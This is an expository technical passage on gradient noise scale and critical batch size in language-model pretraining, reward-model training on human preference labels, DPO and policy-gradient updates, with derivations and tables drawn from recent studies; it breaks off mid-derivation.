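Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size without using the noise scale. They used copies of OLMo 1B and 7B, open language models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved at many points in training. From each copy, they continued training separately with several batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and compared the losses after 2 billion more tokens. They took the critical batch size to be the largest whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. This gives a value for one point in training, whereas older methods give a single value for a whole run.

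The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. Its curve looked similar for the two models. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend as the critical batch size.

This gap is much wider than the one in OpenGNS, and part of it probably comes from the definition. Aach and colleagues point out that the branching test comes closer to finding the largest batch that does no lasting harm than the point where examples start to be wasted. Late in a long run, 2 billion tokens lower the loss very little, so a batch size could waste many of them and still finish within 0.01 of the others. At the plateau, 2 billion tokens are also only about 120 steps. The figure of 17 million tokens is therefore best read as an upper estimate. But both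 studies found the noise scale too low for language models, and a looser definition can't explain the mismatch in the 7B model's trend.

The rise from near zero suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Merrill and colleagues tested this by training OLMo 1B with three batch-size schedules on 608 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. In the schedule with a growing batch, the batch size doubled at 168 billion tokens and again at 503 billion.

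| Batch size in sequences | Steps saved | Loss before the final stage | Final loss | Final loss on correct answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | None | 2.606 | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The last column is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better in all three loss columns. The growing batch saved 43% of the steps and had the lowest final loss, but the small batch did better on the test questions. All the differences are slight. Arguably the more striking result is that the constant large batch took a quarter of the steps and its final loss was only 0.002 worse.

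Other schedules that increase the batch size during training have also worked. Gray and colleagues increased it linearly for a model with 111 million parameters, which did better than with a fixed batch size throughout 2.2 billion tokens of training. Fazla and colleagues tied the batch size to the distance that the parameters had moved. With the same number of tokens, their models reached a lower loss than with either a small or a large fixed batch, and they took less than a tenth as many steps as with the small one.

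In the table, the large batch had a lower loss than the small one before the learning rate fell, but a higher loss afterwards. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied how batch size affects training at a constant learning rate in models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters. Smaller batches needed less data to reach a moderate loss but more data to reach a low one. This contradicts the standard trade-off curve, on which a smaller batch always needs less data. They conclude that the theory of critical batch size fails in this setting and replace it with a minimum and an optimal batch size, both of which rise as the loss falls.

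The conclusion overstates the case against the theory, because Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, while the theory assumes the best one for each. With a small batch and a learning rate that never falls, the parameters keep fluctuating and the loss stops improving early. But many developers hold the learning rate constant for most of a run, so they can't rely on the standard curve.

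### More data or a bigger model

A model's loss falls when it gets bigger and also when it reads more text. Developers usually increase both together, which makes it hard to tell which one raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated them, using models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and the 20% definition. When data grew in proportion to model size, an eightfold increase in size made the critical batch about 2.7 times as large. When they matched all the models to the same 3 billion tokens, it made the critical batch only 1.2 times as large. They then held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the number of training tokens, $D$, which gave

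$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{crit}} \approx 22.91 \times D^{0.47} \text{ tokens}.$$

Ten times as much data thus roughly triples the critical batch size. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) fitted hundreds of runs with a different architecture, dataset and learning-rate schedule, and obtained almost the same exponent. They found that loss alone predicted the critical batch size poorly, because models of different sizes fell on separate lines. This is good evidence against the 2020 law as a general rule.

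Zhang and colleagues also offer theoretical explanations for both findings. With suitable initial settings, very wide networks learn in almost the same way regardless of their exact width, so the critical batch size should not keep growing with width. To explain the growth with data, they analyse linear regression. If most of the remaining error comes from noise in the examples, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent between 0 and 1/2. The measured exponent, 0.47, is near the top of that range.

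The data law appears to conflict with OpenGNS, where noise scales matched at equal loss. A bigger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so the data law predicts a smaller critical batch size for it. But a model that needs a quarter of the tokens should still have about half the critical batch size, and the values range so widely that a factor of two could easily pass for rough agreement. The data law looks safer for planning a run because two groups tested it while varying model size and data separately.

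How far the data law extends is less clear. Merrill and colleagues show that if the critical batch size at each moment grew with the square root of the tokens seen, its average over a run would grow with the square root of the run's length, in line with the data law. But the critical batch size they measured levelled off, which would make the average level off too in very long runs.

The multiplier, 22.91, also seems less dependable than the exponent. For 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 1.2 million tokens. With that much data, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the lowest loss varied by less than 0.001 for batches between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 up to 2 million. Developers who use the formula tend to choose a smaller batch than it gives. *Language Models Improve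 When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applied it to runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, which gives batches of about 390,000 to 4.1 million tokens, and then reduced them by 20%.

Experiments contradict the trade-off curve's implication that a batch of one example uses data most efficiently. In Bergsma and colleagues' study, a model with 610 million parameters had its lowest loss, 2.563, with 252 sequences per batch, compared with 2.579 for 63 and 2.891 for 8,064. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a three-term formula that allows for an optimum at an intermediate batch size.

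### From tokens to sequences

Training software draws whole sequences, not single tokens, so a noise scale in tokens is normally the number of sequences multiplied by their length. Dividing by the length gives the number of separate draws.

| Source | Quantity | Tokens | Tokens per sequence | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Critical batch, largest models | 1–2 million | 1,024 | About 1,000–2,000 |
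| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Batch size used | 3.2 million | 2,048 | About 1,600 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical batch, models under 1 billion parameters | 0.26–1 million | 512 | 512–2,048 |
| Merrill and colleagues | Critical batch at the plateau | 17 million | 4,096 | About 4,100 |
| Aach and colleagues | Noise scale, end of training | 0.5–1 million | Not given | About 500–1,000 if sequences had 1,024 tokens |

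The distinction would be unimportant if the tokens in a sequence were independent, but they share a topic, an author and a vocabulary. A passage about chess pushes the parameters towards chess at hundreds of positions. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a sequence and $\rho$ the average correlation between the gradients of two of them. The sequence then reduces the variance only as much as

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + (T - 1)\rho}$$

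independent tokens would. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens, an invented correlation of just 0.01 leaves the equivalent of 95 independent tokens, and one of 0.001 leaves 672. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) makes a similar correction in its theory of how loss falls with data: dependence within the text lowers the effective sample size but leaves the exponent unchanged.

Sequences aren't perfectly uniform units either. GPT-3's developers packed several short documents into one sequence, which makes its tokens less alike than those of a single long article. Sequence length matters even more in comparisons with older work. The critical batch of the language model that McCandlish and colleagues trained was at least ten times smaller in tokens than the one Kaplan and colleagues reported two years later, but more than twice as large in sequences, because its passages were much shorter.

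## Noise in training a reward model

Pretraining uses so much text that researchers can measure its noise in several ways. Reward models usually train on far less, often in a single pass over tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Apparently no one has published a measurement of their gradient noise scale, so estimates have to start from the gradient formula and how often raters agree. The largest experiment on batch size used votes from an internet forum instead of judgments from hired raters.

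### From a choice to a gradient

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert shows that if each strength is written as $e^r$, only the difference between the two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

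Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

To get a network that produces such scores, developers take a language model and replace its output layer. The new layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Training then makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If $d = r_w - r_l$ is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, the loss on one comparison is $-\log \sigma(d)$, and its gradient is

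$$\nabla L = -\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right)\left(\nabla r_w - \nabla r_l\right).$$

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make. The second is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores. A gradient step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and the step is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

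Suppose the reward model scores one list of career advice 3 points above another. If the rater prefers the higher-scored list, the prediction error is 5%. If the rater prefers the other, the error is 95%, so the gradient is about 20 times as large and points the opposite way. A careless label on an easy pair can therefore contribute a larger gradient than any other comparison in the batch. The gradients for the two choices cancel on average only if raters choose the lower-scored list 5% of the time.

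Gradients differ between comparisons for two reasons. The first is label noise, since another rater might have chosen differently. The second is that each pair has its own prompt and answers, and so its own difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores. This second source of variance would remain even if raters were perfectly reliable.

### Label noise with a single feature

To see the effect of label noise alone, suppose the answers differ only in whether they list all five ideas requested. The reward model has one parameter, which it adds to the score of every complete list. Each comparison pairs a complete list with an incomplete one, and raters correctly choose the complete list with probability $q$.

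An untrained model gives both lists a 50% chance, so every gradient has length ½. It points in the right direction with probability $q$ and in the wrong direction otherwise. The average gradient then has length $(2q - 1)/2$, and the variance is $q(1 - q)$. Dividing the variance by the squared average gives

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{4q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

The noise scale is about 1.2 comparisons if raters are right 84% of the time, and 99 if they are right 55% of the time.

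The same calculation shows why pairs of similar quality are hard to learn from. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true scores differ by a small gap $\Delta$, the noise scale is about $4/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap quadruples it. *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same variance formula for models that plan routes, where computed costs replace human judgement. There too, the signal gets clearer as the difference in quality between the two solutions grows.

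The noise scale is 1.2 only at the start of training. When the model gives the complete list a probability of $p$ and raters are right with probability $q$, the noise scale is $q(1-q)/(q-p)^2$. If raters are right 84% of the time, it reaches 84 when $p$ is 0.80 and about 1,300 when $p$ is 0.83. Next-token prediction has the same problem when the text could continue in more than one way.

### Variety with many features

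Real answers differ in many ways at once. Let $x$ list $k$ feature differences between two answers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Raters choose the first answer with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ contains the weights they give these features. The reward model is again untrained, and its score is a weighted sum of the features.

The gradient for one comparison is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}sx$, where $s$ is +1 if the rater chose the first answer and −1 otherwise. Its squared length averages $k/4$, because every feature contributes ¼. If the preference is weak, $s$ averages about $w \cdot x/2$ for a given pair, which makes the average gradient about $-w/4$. The noise scale is therefore

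$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} \approx \frac{k/4}{|w|^2/16} = \frac{4k}{|w|^2}.$$

If $|w|$ is 0.5, raters pick the truly better answer about 60% of the time. With 1,000 features, the noise scale is then about 16,000 comparisons. Each comparison changes all 1,000 weights, but the raters' preferences correspond to a single direction in weight space, so the changes in all the other directions have to cancel out across comparisons.

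Weak preferences also make labels unreliable, so this formula mixes the two sources of noise. A small change separates them. Suppose that raters know which answer is better but make random mistakes, at the same rate on every pair, and are right with probability $q$. The noise scale becomes

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\pi k}{2(2q-1)^2} - 1.$$

| Features | Perfect labels | 84% right | 55% right |
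|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 156 |
| 100 | 156 | 340 | 15,700 |
| 10,000 | 15,700 | 34,000 | 1.6 million |

(The first row differs from the earlier example because the size of the difference between the answers now varies too.)

The effects of label noise and variety on the noise scale multiply. When there are many features, raters who are right 84% of the time roughly double the noise scale compared with perfect labels. Going from 1 feature to 100 raises it more than a hundredfold. Variety can therefore matter much more than label noise, unless raters are close to guessing.

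These calculations are for an invented model, and nobody knows what value of $k$ would suit a real one. A reward model has billions of parameters, but it starts from a pretrained language model that already represents many useful features, and those features are not independent. So the effective $k$ is probably far smaller than the number of parameters, though it could still be in the thousands.

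### From agreement to reliability

Human preferences come without an answer key, so developers can't observe $q$ directly. They can measure how often two raters agree. If both raters are right with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\right).$$

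Ouyang and colleagues report how often labellers agreed with each other, both for those who produced InstructGPT's training data and for a separate group who produced none of it. They also cite an agreement figure for researchers in earlier work on summaries. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a more recent figure, for which three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports.

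| Raters | Agreement | Implied reliability | Noise scale with one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 84% | 1.2 |
| InstructGPT, separate labellers | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 87% | 0.8 |
| Researchers judging summaries | 73 ± 4% | 84% | 1.2 |
| Experts judging research reports | 71.4% | 83% | 1.3 |

The rates are surprisingly similar for such different tasks. InstructGPT's separate labellers hadn't taken the screening test, but they agreed more often than the training labellers did.

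Under the assumptions above, a model that always chose the better report would match a single expert's label 83% of the time, although experts agreed with each other only 71.4% of the time. The study of research reports treats the 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on those labels, which is too low if the assumptions hold. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. These figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, but they could still be well below the highest accuracy possible.

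The conversion assumes that all raters are equally reliable on all pairs, which is clearly wrong. The experts agreed more about law than about the arts, corresponding to reliabilities of about 85% and 80%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who returned after three days repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (where they had called one answer much better) but only 17 of 29 weak ones (where they had called it slightly better). The paper then trained and tested its reward model only on strong preferences, which gave cleaner labels but left just 291 pairs.

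Uneven reliability can make labels much noisier at the same rate of agreement. Suppose that every rater gives the right answer on 45% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 55%. They would also agree about 72.6% of the time, but would be right only 73% of the time instead of 84%. In the one-feature model, the noise scale would be 3.9 instead of 1.2. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that something like this mixture is realistic, because some responses express a stable preference, others a weak or context-dependent one, and some come from people who have no preference.

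Raters' mistakes may not be independent either. If most raters are biased toward length, they will agree on the longer answer whether or not it is better. Under the formula, this shared bias would count as reliability, and a reward model would learn it as part of the signal. Extra labels on the same pair can average out only the mistakes that raters don't share.

A reward model can still learn from preference labels when the mistakes in them are independent. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Results still improved with more comparisons in much the same way, though the fit was slightly looser.

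### Many comparisons from one ranking

InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. But each answer appears in eight of those comparisons, so every gradient from the ranking combines differences between the same nine score gradients.

A simple calculation shows how much this reduces the value of the extra comparisons. Assume that the nine score gradients vary independently and that the model is untrained. When the software averages all 36 comparisons, the top answer's gradient gets the largest positive weight, the bottom answer's gets the largest negative weight, and the middle one's cancels completely. For a ranking of $K$ answers, the average is as precise as one over

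$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

independent comparisons. For nine answers, this is about 11 instead of 36, and for four answers it is 3.6 instead of 6. A batch of 64 nine-answer rankings would therefore count as roughly 700 comparisons, not 2,304. The true figure is probably lower, because one person produced the whole ranking and any peculiarity in that person's taste affects all of it.

This overlap is also why the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together. Reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same data twice, so developers usually train them for one pass. With shuffled comparisons, a single pass could use each of the nine answers in eight separate updates. When the whole ranking is one batch element, each answer contributes to only one update. This also saves computation, because the network processes each answer only once.

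Lambert also points out that without averaging within each prompt, a ranking of nine answers would have six times as much weight in the loss as a ranking of four, because it has six times as many comparisons. The natural unit for measuring a reward model's noise scale is therefore the prompt with all its comparisons, rather than a single comparison.

### How far apart the answers are

The prediction error isn't the only thing that determines how strongly a comparison affects the model. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined the other factor, the difference between the score gradients. They show that its size is limited by the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers:

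$$|\nabla L| \le \left(1 - \sigma(d)\right) \cdot c \cdot |h_w - h_l|.$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations just before the final scoring layer, and $c$ depends on the network. For the scoring layer, the relation is exact and $c = 1$.

Two computer programs that differ in one faulty line have nearly the same representation. Their score gradients almost cancel, so comparing them barely changes the model, even if the model ranked them wrongly. A refusal and a detailed reply to a dangerous request have very different representations, so comparing them causes a large update. Xie and colleagues confirmed this pattern on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons for reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient was larger when the answers' representations were further apart. Reasoning problems, many of which depend on a single mistake, had the smallest gradients.

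Uneven gradient lengths affect the noise in training as well as which comparisons influence it most. If a tenth of the comparisons have gradients ten times as long as the rest, they account for 92% of the total squared length. The gradient of a batch of 512 comparisons then depends mostly on about 51 of them.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues divided each comparison's loss by the distance between its two answers, relative to a running average. They tested this with two language models of about 2 and 3 billion parameters and two sets of 80,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on reasoning problems and by 1 to 2 points on average, but fell slightly in some other categories.

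It is unclear from the results whether the noise scale fell, because the method also changes which comparisons matter most. The method could also increase the effect of label noise. Two answers may be close together because one contains a small but decisive mistake, or because they are about equally good. In the second case the label is nearly random, and giving it more weight does harm. The method therefore suits carefully checked data better than casual judgements of style.

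### Fifteen million forum comparisons

The largest study of batch size for reward models, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of hired raters. It paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million comparisons. It then used these to train reward models from language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, without repeating any data.

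To choose a batch size, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 256 steps at several sizes, from 2,500 to 40,000 comparisons. Larger batches gave better results throughout this range. They concluded that preference modelling is difficult and benefits from the more accurate estimates that large batches provide.

However, every run had the same number of steps, so runs with larger batches used more data. The model trained on 640,000 comparisons at the smallest batch size and 10.2 million at the largest, 16 times as many. When the number of steps is fixed, the standard trade-off curve predicts that a larger batch will always do at least slightly better, so the experiment doesn't measure the critical batch size.

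The visible improvement from doubling the batch from 20,000 to 40,000 comparisons suggests a critical batch size of at least several thousand. If it were 1,000, the doubling would raise progress per step only from 95% to 98% of the maximum. However, the smaller batches may have done worse because their learning rate was too high for them, which would make the critical batch size look larger than it is.

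Wang and colleagues chose a batch size of 10,000 for their main runs because the data were limited. With 15 million comparisons, this allowed 1,536 steps, whereas a batch size of 40,000 would have allowed fewer than 400. Other developers use much smaller batches. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences with batches of 256, and training for more than one pass over the data didn't improve it. When Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned their own models on only 7,000 comparisons, they used batches of 128.

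These choices reflect the amount of data more than its noise. A dataset of 7,000 comparisons is too small for a batch of 10,000. If the noise scale were also 10,000, even the average gradient over the entire dataset would contain more noise than signal. Pretraining rarely reaches this limit because text is plentiful.

### What more comparisons improved

Wang and colleagues tested the models on several kinds of comparison throughout training. Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but include an error, miss the point or are incomplete. Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. Subjective tests use the preferences of people or of GPT-4, another language model.

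| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily |
| Objective | No improvement | Weak improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Loss fell steadily |
| Subjective | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The subjective results are the most relevant to ordinary preference training, and they are discouraging. Averaging over more data removes random noise, but it doesn't help where forum voters and test judges want different things. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the problem. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which voters had preferred the shorter one. The model relied less on length as training went on, but some of the test judges favoured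 long answers.

Style can't be the whole explanation, though. Correcting for length and formatting changed the results considerably on public votes and GPT-4's judgements, but made little difference on a set labelled by trained annotators, where the loss also hadn't improved with more data. Wang and colleagues leave this question open.

They also compared models trained on narrow margins of one or two votes with models trained on margins of eleven or more. The two groups did about equally well overall, though one would expect narrow margins to be less reliable labels. The narrow-margin models did worse on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%), better on a similar collection called RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%), and nearly the same on the other three sets of tests. This fits the calculation above, in which moderate label noise matters less than variety. It isn't strong evidence, because a large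 margin may simply mean that many people read the question.

Wang and colleagues' other test is less convincing. They used an existing reward model to discard the comparisons it disagreed with, then trained a new model on the discarded ones. The new model got only 16 to 20% of RewardBench right, so reversing its choices would have made it right 80 to 84% of the time. They take this as a sign that the discarded votes express real preferences rather than noise, but the selection alone would produce the same result. Every discarded label is by definition the opposite of the existing model's choice, so a model trained on them learns to make the opposite choice, even if the original votes were random.

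Reward models fine-tuned on other preference data still generally did better when they started from a model trained on forum votes than from an ordinary language model, and the benefit tended to be larger when there were few comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons, training on forum votes first raised accuracy on one adversarial test from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy only from 83.4% to 85.7%.

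### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score by how much more likely the policy has become to write it than a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the gradient for one comparison as

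$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \hat{r})\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\right],$$

$$\hat{r} = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference gives to it, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the difference. The formula has the same structure as the Bradley-Terry gradient, a prediction error multiplied by the difference between two answers' gradients. When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so the prediction error is ½ for every comparison and the one-feature calculation applies unchanged.

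DPO avoids the errors of a separate reward model, but not noisy labels or varied comparisons. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. One choice between two answers therefore raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer and lowers that of every token in the other, including the many that didn't affect the choice.

Prompts whose answers are about equally good make the problem worse. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a prompt's average DPO gradient must be small if the preference probabilities for all its pairs of answers are similar. The theorem doesn't limit the gradient of each comparison, so comparisons between evenly matched answers can still produce large gradients in opposite directions, which add a lot of noise and very little signal.

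Li and colleagues come closest to measuring the noise. They trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, judged the answers, and recorded how much the length of the gradient varied. They divided the prompts into three groups according to how much the model's own sampled answers varied in predictability. The variance in gradient length was 2.7 to 3.2 times as large for the most variable group as for the least. It also changed with the difference in quality between the two answers, but the paper isn't consistent about which end of that scale means a clear preference.

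Their explanation of the second effect also has a gap. They argue that the prediction error varies most when the two answers are similar in quality, because the score difference then stays near zero. But a score difference near zero gives a prediction error near ½, so the error hardly varies.

These variances describe only the length of the gradient, not its direction, and Li and colleagues don't divide them by the squared length of the average gradient, so they aren't noise scales. Prompts with three times the variance might also have a stronger signal. The usual method of comparing gradient lengths at two batch sizes could give a first estimate of a reward model's noise scale. Batch size would need to be counted in whole prompts, and the measurement would need to be repeated during training because the noise should grow as the model learns.

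## Noise in policy-gradient updates

Sampling more rollouts takes more computation but no extra human judgements, so a developer can make the policy's batches as large as the available computing resources allow. The update is still noisy because the policy learns only from the answers it happens to sample, and each answer gets one score for hundreds of tokens.

### From a score to a gradient

In next-token prediction, the text names the right token and the software can differentiate the loss directly. A score for a finished answer doesn't say which token should have been different. The policy gradient gets around this by working with the probabilities of whole answers. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $R(y)$ is the answer's score, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi(y)R(y)$ over all possible answers. Only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters,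 so the gradient is

$$g = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The second step is what Lambert calls the log-derivative trick, which uses the fact that $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. It turns a sum over every possible answer, which nobody could compute, into an average over answers sampled from the policy. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one rollout of $T$ tokens gives the estimate

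$$\hat{g} = R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams described in 1992. Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely. The software moves the parameters along this gradient, not against it, because reward should go up.

The policy-gradient estimate is correct on average, but it multiplies every token's term by the same score. If a list of career advice scores 0.8, the update reinforces every comma and arbitrary word choice along with the idea that earned the score. Only an average over many lists can show which tokens tend to go with high scores.

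Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The baseline contributes $b$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that this works only if the baseline is independent of the answer being updated. The average score of the other answers to the same prompt meets this condition, but the group average in GRPO doesn't quite, because it includes the answer itself. According to Wei and colleagues, including it makes the average gradient slightly shorter but doesn't change its direction, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

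### One decision with two options

In the simplest example, an answer is a single choice between two options. The right option earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The policy's only parameter is a logit $z$, and it picks the right option with probability $p = \sigma(z)$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the right option and $-p$ for the wrong one.

Without a baseline, a wrong choice changes nothing, because its reward is zero. A right choice, which happens with probability $p$, gives a gradient of $1-p$. The average is $p(1-p)$ and the variance is $p(1-p)^3$, so

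$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With the expected reward $p$ as the baseline, a right choice gives $(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one gives $p^2$. Both now push the logit in the right direction. The average is the same as before, and the noise scale is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

A supervised label that names the right option gives a gradient of $1-p$ every time, so its noise scale is zero.

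| Success rate $p$ | No baseline | Baseline $p$ | Supervised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 7.1 | 0 |

When the success rate is 1%, the difficulty is finding the right option at all. The right option has a 37% chance of never coming up in 100 samples, and the baseline hardly helps. The average gradient is also only 0.0099, a hundred times smaller than the 0.99 from a label.

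The last row looks wrong, since the baseline makes the noise worse. In this example it does so whenever $p$ is above two thirds. The expected reward is the usual baseline, but it isn't always the one that minimises the variance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, give the formula for the best constant baseline, which weights each reward by the squared length of that answer's log-probability gradient:

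$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,|\nabla \log \pi(y)|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[|\nabla \log \pi(y)|^2\right]}.$$

For the single decision this is $1-p$, which removes all the noise at every success rate. That is possible only because there are two options, so if one fails, the other must be right. A failed answer from a language model rules out only one of a vast number of possible answers.

Baselines matter much more when all the rewards are far from zero. This can easily happen with a reward model, since training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores. Suppose the two options above score 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0. At $p = 0.5$, the noise scale without a baseline rises from 1 to 441. Every choice now gets a large positive score, so the update reinforces whatever the policy just did. Subtracting the average score reduces the noise scale to zero. Wei and colleagues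 found an extreme case in their simulated pendulum task. With an untrained policy and episodes of five actions, the noise scale was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 for GRPO.

### One score for five hundred tokens

Now suppose that the choice between right and wrong is only the first token of an answer with $T$ tokens. Each of the other tokens is a coin flip between two equally good wordings and has a logit of its own. These logits have an average gradient of zero, but each sampled answer still pushes them up or down by half of $R - b$. With the baseline $p$, the noise scale becomes

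$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)} + \frac{T-1}{4p(1-p)}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, this is simply $T-1$. For an answer of 500 tokens, the results are as follows.

| Success rate $p$ | No baseline | Baseline $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12,800 | 12,700 |
| 0.1 | 1,550 | 1,390 |
| 0.5 | 999 | 499 |
| 0.9 | 13,900 | 1,390 |
| 0.99 | 1.26 million | 12,700 |

Almost all of this noise comes from tokens that made no difference to the score. The baseline did harm in the last row of the earlier table, but here it reduces the noise tenfold at the same success rate. Nearly every answer succeeds, and without the baseline each success reinforces 499 arbitrary choices at full strength.

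Li and colleagues compare this accumulation to a random walk, but some tokens contribute more noise than others. Li and colleagues approximate a token's share of the noise by the squared length of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, which depends only on the predicted probabilities. By this measure, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% contributes on average about 4% as much noise as a coin flip. An answer of 500 tokens with only 50 real choices is therefore much less noisy than one would expect from the table.

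A perfect critic would remove the extra noise. Once the first token is there, the final score is settled, so the critic's prediction would stay the same from then on and the later tokens would get no credit or blame. Li and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute. They calculated a separate baseline for each position from the group's scores, giving more weight to answers that had accumulated more noise so far. On reasoning tasks, not human preferences, four answers per prompt then performed as well as 32, and the number of tokens fell by more than 65%. Like GRPO's average, the baseline includes the score of the answer being judged, which introduces bias. They call this bias negligible because it shrinks as the group grows, but it is less obviously negligible in a group of four.

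### How fast the noise can grow with length

In the 500-token example the noise grows in proportion to length. Wei and colleagues prove that it can't grow faster than that under certain conditions. Let the total reward always lie between 0 and 1, and let $C$ be an upper limit on the average squared length of a single token's log-probability gradient. For answers of $H$ tokens, the variance $V$ of the REINFORCE estimate and its noise scale then satisfy

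$$V \le CH, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} \le \frac{CH}{|g|^2} - 1.$$

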